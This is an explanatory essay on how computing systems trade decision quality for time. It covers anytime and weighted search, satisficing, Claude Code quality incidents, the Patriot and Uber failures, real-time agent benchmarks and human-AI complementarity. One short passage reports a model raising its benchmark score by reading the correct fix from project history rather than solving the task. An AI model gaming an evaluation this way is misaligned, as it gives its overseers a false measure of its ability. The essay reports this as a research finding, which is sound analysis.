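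Two components are easy to handle. Suppose a repair system makes a diagnosis and then plans the repair, with qualities 1 − e^(−2x) and 1 − e^(−y) after x and y seconds, and that the quality of the whole is the sum of the two. If the total time is T seconds, Zilberstein's formula gives the diagnosis

x = (ln 2 + T) / 3

If the machine has half a second in total, it should give the diagnosis 80% of that time, because the diagnosis improves faster at first than the repair plan. If it has three seconds, it should give the diagnosis only 41%, because by then extra time improves the diagnosis little but still improves the repair plan.

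Zilberstein shows that a designer can also quickly find the best division of computing time in a larger system, working on one small part at a time, if no two components share an intermediate result, better input always leads to better output, and each component has only a few inputs. Sharing makes the best division harder to find because time spent on a shared result affects every component that uses it. For systems with shared results, Zilberstein offers faster methods that may miss the best division, so the answer may be worse than the system could have produced in the same time.

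A proof that a problem is NP-complete concerns the worst case, and a rough solution may be good enough in practice. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who has to catch a bus that leaves in 30 minutes and doesn't know how long each of several routes to the station would take to plan or to travel. The researchers prove that dividing planning time among options like these is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. In their experiments, however, a fast approximation did almost as well as a much slower search.

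The machine may also have to decide which options to examine. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig for gold at one site, silver at another or copper at a third, or not dig. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, and not digging is worth 1. The chance that gold is present is one in eight, and silver and copper each have an even chance. The robot has five units of time. Testing for silver takes three units, and testing for gold or copper takes two each, so it can't run all three tests.

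The best plan is to test for silver first. If the robot finds it, only gold could be better, so it should test for gold next. If not, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there. This raises the expected value from 1.5 without tests to about 2.3.

Metareasoning also takes time. Lin points out that a machine trying to divide its time perfectly between planning and metareasoning must also decide how long to spend working out that division, and so on without end. Lin's programs avoid this by assuming, at each step, that the next step of planning will be the last. This ignores improvements that later planning could find, such as the path through the gap. However, the rover can reconsider after every move, so acting too soon may be easier to correct than in a one-off decision.

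### A limit on how bad the answer can be

Some algorithms save time and still guarantee that the answer is not too far from the best. Weighted A* search, which goes back to work by the computer scientist Ira Pohl in 1970, is a well-known example. Ordinary A* search finds a cheapest path by always extending the most promising partial path. It ranks each one by

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the destination. Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number W of at least 1:

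f = g + W × h

With a larger W, the search gives more priority to places that seem close to the goal, so it usually examines far fewer paths, though on some problems it examines more.

Suppose the driver can go through town A, 2 km away and 8 km from the destination, or town B, 9 km away and 3 km from the destination. The best route goes through A and is 10 km long. If the estimates are exact, ordinary A* gives A a score of 2 + 8 = 10 and B a score of 9 + 3 = 12, so it chooses A. With W = 2, A scores 2 + 2 × 8 = 18 and B scores 9 + 2 × 3 = 15. The search goes through B, reaches the destination with a score of 12, and stops with a route 2 km longer than the best one.

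The path the search returns never costs more than W times as much as the best one. Until the search finishes, its list of partial paths always includes one that follows the best path up to some point. That partial path's score is g + W × h, which is at most W × (g + h). Because h never overestimates the remaining cost, g + h is at most the cost of the best path, so the score is at most W times that cost. The search stops only when a complete path has the lowest score on the list. A complete path's score is its cost, so the returned path costs no more than the partial path's score.

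A program can use this as an anytime algorithm by starting with a W of 3, for example, and repeating the search with smaller values while time remains. It could then tell the user that the current route is at most 50% longer than the best one, which is much more informative than the route alone. The guarantee applies only to the program's map, so it does not hold if a bridge on the route has closed and the map does not show it.

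### What "rational" means for a limited decider

A rational decision is usually defined as the one with the highest expected value given the available evidence. By that standard, almost every machine described here is irrational, because it stops before it finds that decision. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed a more realistic standard, satisficing, in the 1950s. A satisficer sets a level that is good enough and takes the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above £300,000.

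The fixed-quality rule in the path-planning experiments was a rigid form of satisficing, and it did very badly when delay carried a heavy penalty. Simon's version is more flexible, because the acceptable level of quality falls when good options are hard to find. For example, a seller who has had no suitable offer for two months would lower the price. But satisficing includes no rule for where the level should start or how quickly it should fall, so two satisficers with the same goals can behave quite differently.

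Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a more exact definition in 1995. A program is bounded optimal if no other program, running on the same computer in the same environment, would achieve a higher expected utility. Applying the idea to programs rather than single decisions also avoids Lin's endless series of problems, because the designer can look for a good program in advance and the machine doesn't have to justify each second of thought while it runs. Finding such a program can be very hard, so they also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if it matches the best one when given a computer that is faster by some constant factor. Repeated runs of doubling length, which lengthen the computing time by at most a factor of four, fit that standard well.

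Suppose a computer can run only two programs for sorting letters. The fast one takes one second per letter and is right 90% of the time, while the careful one takes three seconds and is right 99% of the time. If 60 letters arrive each minute, the fast program sorts 54 correctly on average. The careful one has time for only 20, of which it sorts about 19.8 correctly, and leaves 40 unsorted. The fast program is therefore bounded optimal, even though it sends six letters a minute to the wrong place. If only 20 letters arrive each minute, the careful program is better, because it sorts about 19.8 correctly and the fast one sorts 18. Even when the fast program is the better choice, a clerk should expect one in ten of the letters in its trays to be in the wrong place.

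## How saving time leads to wrong decisions in deployed systems

People who save time in deployed systems often don't know what errors will result, unlike whoever installs the fast letter-sorting program, who knows how many to expect. A machine may stop too early, approximate a step in its calculation, throw away information it needs later, or answer after the situation has changed.

### Stopping too early

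Claude Code is an Anthropic tool in which an AI model reads, writes and runs code. When Anthropic added the model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort had shown "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks in internal tests, and it also used up subscribers' allowances more slowly. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April.

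A small fall in an average score can hide a large fall on difficult work. Suppose high effort solves all of 90 easy tasks and 8 of 10 hard ones, while medium effort solves all the easy tasks but only 4 of the hard ones. The total drops from 98 to 94, but someone who uses the tool only for hard tasks gets half as many right answers. In the stopping calculation described earlier, the new default gave quality too little weight for that person.

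*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that Claude Code used to read several files before changing anything, but had begun to edit first, read less and make more mistakes. One would expect this from a model that stops thinking too soon, but the analysis dates the shift to a period that began in late February, before the default changed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because the company had also stopped displaying the model's full reasoning.

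### Why most users kept the lower default

Anthropic announced the lower default in a pop-up, then added notices at start-up and a visible effort selector. Most users still kept medium effort, and the company doesn't explain why. Nolan reports that many users complained that Anthropic had not made the change clear, and that people with the Pro versions of two related products couldn't change the setting.

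*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It calls reasoning effort a "credence good", an economists' term for something whose value the buyer can't judge even after using it, such as some car repairs. The user can't tell whether less thinking would have been enough for a program that works, or whether more would have helped one that fails. Running the task again at another setting would show this, but it's rarely worth doing.

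Keeping the default may also have been sensible. If medium effort was nearly as good for most tasks, many users got faster answers with little loss of quality. Users who lost more quality had no second answer to compare with the one they got, and a quick reply can make a machine seem more reliable.

Some users suspected that Anthropic had cut the model's effort because it was short of computing power. The company denies degrading its models to cope with demand, and nothing it has published settles the question. Its claim that it never intentionally degrades its models is true here only in the narrow sense that the model itself stayed the same. The company chose to have it think less and expected slightly worse results.

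### Approximating a step

An AI model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, discards the very unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. Sorting the probabilities is slow because a large model runs on many chips, which have to exchange data. On one type of chip, Anthropic therefore used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method could make mistakes about the least likely candidates, but these would hardly matter because the model would seldom pick those tokens.

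In late August 2025 the method sometimes dropped the most probable token instead. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If the method drops "Paris", the model has to choose among words with a combined probability of 3%.

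In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was disappearing and wrote a workaround. They later found a cause. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens first. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it, but it had also been hiding a compiler bug.

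The bug was hard to catch because it appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic says its tests missed the bug partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and two other faults were causing different symptoms at the same time. The company confirmed that the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected two other models.

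During the investigation, engineers found that the exact method was no longer too slow to use, so the approximation had become largely unnecessary before it failed. They switched to the exact method and accepted a minor loss of efficiency.

Rounding is also an approximation. During the Gulf War in 1991, it contributed to 28 deaths when an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks. The US government's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated the software. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tick introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second.

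GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) shows how the timing error grew. After 8 hours of running, it was 0.03 seconds, which shifted the predicted position of a Scud by 55 metres. After 100 hours, roughly how long the battery at Dhahran had been running, the error was 0.34 seconds and the shift was 687 metres. To avoid processing irrelevant objects, the radar looked for the missile only in a limited area around the predicted position, so by then it was looking in the wrong place.

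The computer was a 1970s design with limited capacity for precise calculation, and its designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours before it moved. The rounding was harmless within those limits. The audit doesn't say that the designers chose this precision to save time.

Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The system would lose a target at a shift of 50%, which would take about 20 hours if the shift grew in proportion to running time. But GAO found that army officials hadn't used the data to work this out, because they assumed nobody ran the system for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset its clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

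### Discarding information

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made its previous changes. The servers also store recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next reply faster and cheaper. If the user is away for long enough, the cache drops the conversation and the servers must reprocess all of it. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change that was meant to reduce this processing by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

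A bug made the program keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program discarded even the reasoning behind that step. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it did, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and use tools oddly.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which most tests probably never reach. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce internally. One of them changed how the tool displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, later found the bug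 when engineers gave it the faulty code and the surrounding files, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Chosen trades and faults

The lower effort setting and the deleted reasoning affected users at overlapping times and looked similar from outside. Anthropic chose the lower setting deliberately, having estimated how much quality would be lost. It saved time as intended, and many users could reverse it by changing a setting. The deleted reasoning resulted from a fault in an optimisation, and nobody had agreed to the loss of quality. The optimisation may not have saved anything, because the repeated deletions forced the servers to reprocess conversations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.

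Engineers accepted that the fast method for ranking tokens would make small errors among unlikely tokens, but a compiler bug caused it to make large errors among likely ones.

Users need to know which kind of problem they have, because raising the effort setting doesn't repair a fault. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found the tool "extremely sloppy". Nolan published the quote on 14 April and Papailiopoulos was describing the previous two weeks, so the deleted reasoning may have been the cause.

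A company can also trade quality for brevity without knowing it. On 16 April Anthropic instructed its models to write at most 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. When engineers ran a broader set of tests, one showed a drop of 3%, and they removed the instruction on 20 April.

### Reacting too late

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did next.

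| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software classes her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.7–44.8 | The class switches between vehicle and unknown object several times |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane |
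| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay deliberately because it was worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. During the delay, the software held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. This made the car slower to react in order to reduce false alarms, not to save computation.

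The trade depended on an attentive operator, but the software didn't warn her when the delay began. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor both the road and the automated system. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about operators' attention, which tends to drift in such work. The company had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, partly to run more cars.

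The delay probably made the crash worse, but the car would have hit the pedestrian even without it. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at once with the greatest force the software allowed would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to somewhat under 20 mph. This estimate overstates the reduction, because another rule limited how abruptly the braking could increase. The software was also designed not to brake hard at all if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision.

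Most of the lost time came earlier, because the software ignored an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating a woman who was walking across the road as stationary or as moving along it. Nothing in the report indicates that this saved computing. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept the positions and allowed for people crossing away from marked crossings. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

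Uber also removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so the delay might still have prevented some false alarms at higher speeds.

### Acting while the situation changes

AI models face a similar problem when they control a program that keeps running while they think. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) tested models on 50 games and web tasks, such as steering a moving snake towards apples or winning a live auction. In one version the clock stopped while the model thought, and in another it kept running. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the clock stopped and 14% with it running. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. The best of the 12 models tested completed 44% in real time.

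Higher effort improved the results of all six models the researchers compared when the clock was stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42% to 58%. With the clock running, the same increase in effort lowered its success rate from 16% to 8%.

Slow servers could explain some of this, so the researchers also used a simulated clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model wrote. With this clock, Opus 5 fell from 44% at low effort to 30% at high effort, while another model, Kimi K3, rose from 24% to 36%. More thinking under a deadline therefore helps some models and harms others, even when server speed makes no difference.

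In Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol closed bookings for two cancelled cruises. An update then reopened one of them, and the new screen showed the change, but the model continued without closing it again. Tang and colleagues attribute 41% of the failures in real time to such problems with timing or changing information. A faster model isn't necessarily better, however. One that usually answered in under a second succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks.

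In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied time pressure and difficulty separately in three games. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had plenty of time and 0.05 when it had little. In one game it steered a snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was planning. An agent that always answered quickly kept up under time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

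Cutting off a long train of thought at the deadline worked even worse. In one comparison, a model interrupted this way scored 0.01, while a model that didn't think at length scored 0.39. The interrupted model usually had no useful move ready, like a contract algorithm stopped early. The researchers did better by running a planner and a quick model in parallel and letting the quick model read the planner's unfinished reasoning. This scored 0.58 under the heaviest time pressure.

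### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Anthropic writes that "in general, the longer the model thinks, the better the output". Where there is no deadline, recent results for the leading models support this. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the kind of data work that large companies do. Its average scores at each effort setting include these:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
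|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 5.9 points lower at medium effort than at high effort. Anthropic reduced the effort setting of an earlier model by the same step in March. The two weaker models score slightly lower above medium effort, though these declines could be chance. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as colleagues in a simulated organisation, raising effort from low to the highest setting increased Opus 5.5's success rate by 26.3 percentage points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 13.5.

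Much of the improvement can also appear only at higher effort settings. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests the scientific judgement of AI agents, partly by scoring the ranges they give for uncertain quantities. Compared with its default setting, Opus 5.5 scored 2.9 times better at high effort and 28 times better at extra-high. It wrote about nine times as much at extra-high as at high. Someone who tried only the high setting would have missed most of the improvement.

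Results for older models are less favourable. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, task and supporting software. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. The paper's summary says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but that count includes ties.

Longer thinking can also make a model worse at easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits they had if they had an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the researchers had it think longer. Its written reasoning suggests that it tried to use all the information in the question.

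On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but only when the researchers didn't set the length of its reasoning. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already failing to solve a question. The researchers designed these questions to expose the problem, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

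In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) interrupted six open models at many points in their reasoning and had them answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64% of the thinking came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below that peak. But the researchers could identify the peak only by marking the answers afterwards, and picking the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates its height. Most of the later steps made no measurable difference.

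In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested mainly small models that work with images and text. Stopping each model as soon as it reached a right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. This comparison favours early stopping because it counts lucky guesses. A model that made ten independent random guesses on a question with four options would be right at least once 94% of the time.

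Luck can't fully explain these reversals, though, because the models abandoned a right answer in 24% of cases when they had to write their own answer, compared with 11% when they chose from a list, where lucky guesses are easier. Caldarella and colleagues also found that ending the reasoning earlier saved computation but didn't prevent the reversals. A useful rule for when to stop would have to detect whether the answer is right, which is usually what the user needs to know too.

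Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort settings. On one set of 89 computing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At the higher setting it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Each task ran only once per setting, and when the researchers repeated runs on another test, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The drop therefore doesn't show that the extra thinking did harm, though it does show that someone who chooses a higher setting for a single task may get a worse answer.

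Higher effort can also raise a score without better reasoning. In one set of programming tasks, the correct repair was sometimes visible in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted web access, the model's success rate at extra-high fell from 77% to 59%.

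## When human and machine mistakes can cancel out

A person and a machine can correct each other only if they make different mistakes, and their limits differ in some ways. People tire and are inconsistent, so a doctor may read the same scan differently on two days. A formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but it also repeats its mistakes under the same conditions. Any Patriot battery that ran for 100 hours would have had the same clock error as the one at Dhahran. AI models are less consistent than formulas because they generate words partly at random, but running a model again doesn't supply a fact missing from its inputs.

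### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that a person may know but a formula leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If you know that he broke his leg this morning, you should ignore the formula. It has no input for broken legs, and nobody could list in advance every unusual event that might keep a professor at home.

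People can also see broken legs where there are none, so special knowledge helps only if they can tell it from an ordinary hunch. Suppose the formula is right on 90 evenings out of 100, and 3 of its 10 errors come from facts that the professor's friend knows. If the friend overrules it only on those three evenings, 93 predictions are right. If the friend also overrules it on ten other evenings because of hunches that are no better than chance, the total falls to about 84.

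People may also fail to use special knowledge they have. For example, once they saw the AI's reasoning, they gave less weight to the "personality fit" rating described earlier.

### Different errors are not enough

In the example of a hundred yes-or-no cases, the person alone is right in 70 and the machine in 80. The table compares three ways their errors could overlap. The best possible result comes from always picking the right answer when the two disagree, and the worst from always picking the wrong one.

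| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Best possible | Worst possible | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person also makes every error the machine makes | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| The earlier example | 58 | 34 | 8 | 92 | 58 | 75 |
| No errors in common | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 75 |

If the person makes all the machine's errors and ten more, the pair can't beat the machine. The less their errors overlap, the more the pair could gain or lose. Settling every disagreement with a coin toss would give 75 right answers on average, however much the errors overlapped. Complementarity therefore requires different errors, but they aren't enough, because someone still has to pick the right answer when the two disagree.

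People can easily spot some machine errors. *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025) describes an image-recognition model that mistook a Chihuahua for an Abyssinian cat, and calls mistakes that people wouldn't make "non-human errors".

Other tasks are hard for people and machines for the same reason. Estévez Almenzar also had people judge 543 pairs of face photographs. Among the pairs that face-recognition models had wrongly matched, people were less sure that the photographs showed two different people when the two looked alike in gender and ethnicity. A witness who checks a face-recognition match, as in Robert Dillon's case, has the same difficulty.

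### Correlation and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how far human and machine errors overlap. They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort distorted versions of 1,200 photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. On some images, six people all answered correctly with high confidence when at most one of the five programs did. On other images, at least four programs were right and at most one person was.

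Their statistical model assumes that the person and the program each form a hidden score for every category, and that the right category tends to score higher. The two sets of scores may be correlated, since an image that is hard for the program may also be hard for the person. The researchers used images with known answers to estimate this correlation and how well each side's confidence predicted its accuracy. For a new image, the model calculated the most probable category from both answers and each side's confidence.

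The scores of a person and a program had a correlation of about 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. People therefore share blind spots about as much as programs do, and a second person may repeat an error that a program would avoid.

The researchers' theory shows how much the correlation matters. Let a be one member's ability, meaning how far the right category's score stands out from the others compared with the random variation in the scores. If two equally able members have a correlation of ρ, the ability of the pair is

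a × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

For a question with two possible answers, where each member alone is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation, ρ | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 0.7 | 81.9% |
| 0.4 | 84.3% |
| 0 | 88.3% |

The gain shrinks quickly when one side is more accurate than the other. By the same theory, at a correlation of 0.4, a person who is right 70% of the time would raise a machine's accuracy from 80% to only 80.7%. Even that assumes both sides' full scores are combined ideally, which no doctor or clerk could do in their head.

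Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test of complementarity than the one used so far. A person paired with a program had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs. In 320 comparisons, the mixed pair did so only if the person and the program were about equally accurate. Within that range, adding a program that was less accurate than the person could still help more than adding a second person.

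Using confidence also made the combination more accurate. On the most distorted images, the combination was right 74.8% of the time when the model used both sides' confidence and allowed for the categories each side tended to confuse, compared with 63.6% without any of this information. The programs' confidence made the largest difference, probably because each program gave a probability for each of the 16 categories, while people only rated their confidence in their chosen answer as low, medium or high.

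In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, a regression that weights each answer by its confidence. They applied it to some of the same images and to a new task, in which neuroscientists and three versions of the AI model Llama 2 had to choose which of two summaries of a study was real. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of models.

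When the regression ignored confidence, teams with an expert were no longer reliably better on the neuroscience task. On the images, ignoring confidence made no difference to teams of people and programs, unlike in the earlier study. Confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the researchers think the programs' confidence carried little information because they gave high probabilities to nearly all their answers.

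Yáñez and colleagues avoided the models that did best on the neuroscience task because a vastly better machine might leave people with nothing to add. Today's leading models are far stronger than Llama 2, so the result may no longer hold for this task. In both studies, a computer combined the answers using weights learned from questions with known answers, so nobody had to decide which side to believe when the person and the machine disagreed.

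### Why the weights have to vary

A person who combines the two judgements has to rely on the machine more in some cases than in others. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, illustrate this with doctors who grade a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm is off by 0.50. There are two equally common types of patient. The "weight" is how much the doctor's own judgement influences the combined result.

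| | Doctor's error, types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's error, types 1 and 2 | Weight on doctor, types 1 and 2 | Average combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor relies on the wrong side | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.79 |
| Doctor relies on the right side | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.53 |
| Same weights, more varied errors | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |
| Same weights, both sides worse on type 1 | 1.48, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.47 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |

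When the doctor relies mainly on the worse judgement for each type of patient, the combination is worse than either the doctor or the algorithm alone. Relying mainly on the better judgement lowers the error to 0.53, which is still worse than the algorithm. The combination beats both only when the doctor relies mainly on the better judgement and the gap between doctor and algorithm is wide enough. The last row shows that the two can complement each other even when both are less accurate on the same patients, as long as one is much less accurate on them than the other.

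The average combined error in this model is

A + w(H − A) − C

where A and H are the average errors of the algorithm and the human, w is the average weight on the human, and C (a covariance) measures how far that weight rises on the cases where the human does better relative to the algorithm. In the second row, listening to the less accurate doctor costs 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and shifting the weight gains only 0.10. In the third, the cost is the same but the gain is 0.175.

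If the weight never changes, C is zero and the result lies between A and H, so Donahue and colleagues conclude that fixed weights can never produce complementarity. But they assume that the combined error on each type of case lies between the two separate errors, which isn't true of every task. If a doctor grades a patient one step too high and the algorithm grades the same patient one step too low, a simple average of the two grades is exactly right. Fixed weights can therefore work well for numerical estimates whose errors are in opposite directions. A yes-or-no decision has no halfway answer, so the limit on fixed weights is harder to avoid.

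Under the same assumption, complementarity is also impossible if one side is at least as good as the other on every type of case. Doctors may still have something to add to an algorithm that outperforms them on average, but not to one that outperforms them on every type of patient.

Donahue and colleagues also prove that when a combination beats both the doctor and the machine, it can't have a lower error than the doctor alone for every group of patients. In the third row, the average error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46, although the average over all patients falls. If types 1 and 2 were men and women, a hospital might reasonably reject the combination despite its lower average error.

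### No guarantee from confidence alone

If a person and a machine each state a probability, a fixed rule can turn the two into a yes or no, for example by averaging them or following whichever side is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that every such rule does worse than the less accurate side in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same side. This holds even if both sides are perfectly calibrated.

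Here is one such situation, with a hundred patients:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Machine's probability of illness | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 90% | 90% | 72 |
| 8 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 8 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 12 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

In this example, a doctor and a machine judge the same 100 patients, and both are calibrated. The doctor gives 80 patients a 90% probability of being ill, and 72 of them are. The doctor gives the other 20 a 20% probability, and 4 of them are ill. The machine's figures are the same, but it gives 20% to a partly different group of patients. Each alone makes the right decision for 88 patients. They disagree about 16 patients, all of whom are healthy. Following the more confident side means following the 90% in each of these cases, so only 80 decisions are right. Averaging gives these patients a 55% probability of being ill, which leads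 to the same wrong decisions.

The doctor's 90% is accurate across all the patients who get that figure, but not across those where the machine disagrees. Anyone who had studied past disagreements would know that these patients were never ill. By answering "not ill" in every disagreement, they would be right for 96 patients. That rule would fail badly in other situations, and the probabilities alone don't show when it will work.

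The proof generalises this construction. If a rule sometimes goes against the doctor, one can invent a set of patients for whom that is the wrong choice, and add others to keep both the doctor and the machine calibrated. One can then do the same for the machine and combine the two sets.

The only exception is complete certainty, and a probability of 99% isn't enough. If a calibrated doctor says that an illness is certain, it is always right to follow the doctor, because nothing the machine reports could change that. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one side could make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes.

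The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible situation, and the bad situations may be rare in practice. Peng and colleagues note that combining judgements can work if their errors are independent, or if someone has learned from past cases how the human's and machine's answers relate. The combinations that Steyvers, Yáñez and their colleagues tested were trained on such cases, but a doctor who sees a machine's percentage for the first time has no such training.

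### Counting the corrections

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, start from the disagreements themselves. They define two conditions:

- Human correction holds if, when the person's view prevails over the machine's, the machine is wrong more often than right.
- Algorithmic correction holds if, when the machine's view prevails over the person's, the person is wrong more often than right.

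They prove that the two conditions together are sufficient for complementarity if the final decision always keeps an answer on which the person and the machine agree. Under that restriction, the conditions are also necessary, because the pair's decision differs from the machine's only when the person overrules it. Each rightful overruling adds a correct decision and each wrongful one removes one, so the pair beats the machine only if rightful overrulings outnumber wrongful ones. By the same argument, the pair beats the person only if the machine's answer rightly replaces the person's more often than it wrongly does.

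If the machine is more accurate than the person, a pair that beats the machine also beats the person. We therefore only need to check whether the person overrules the machine rightly more often than wrongly. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the person did so rightly 8 times and wrongly 4 times, so the pair beat the machine.

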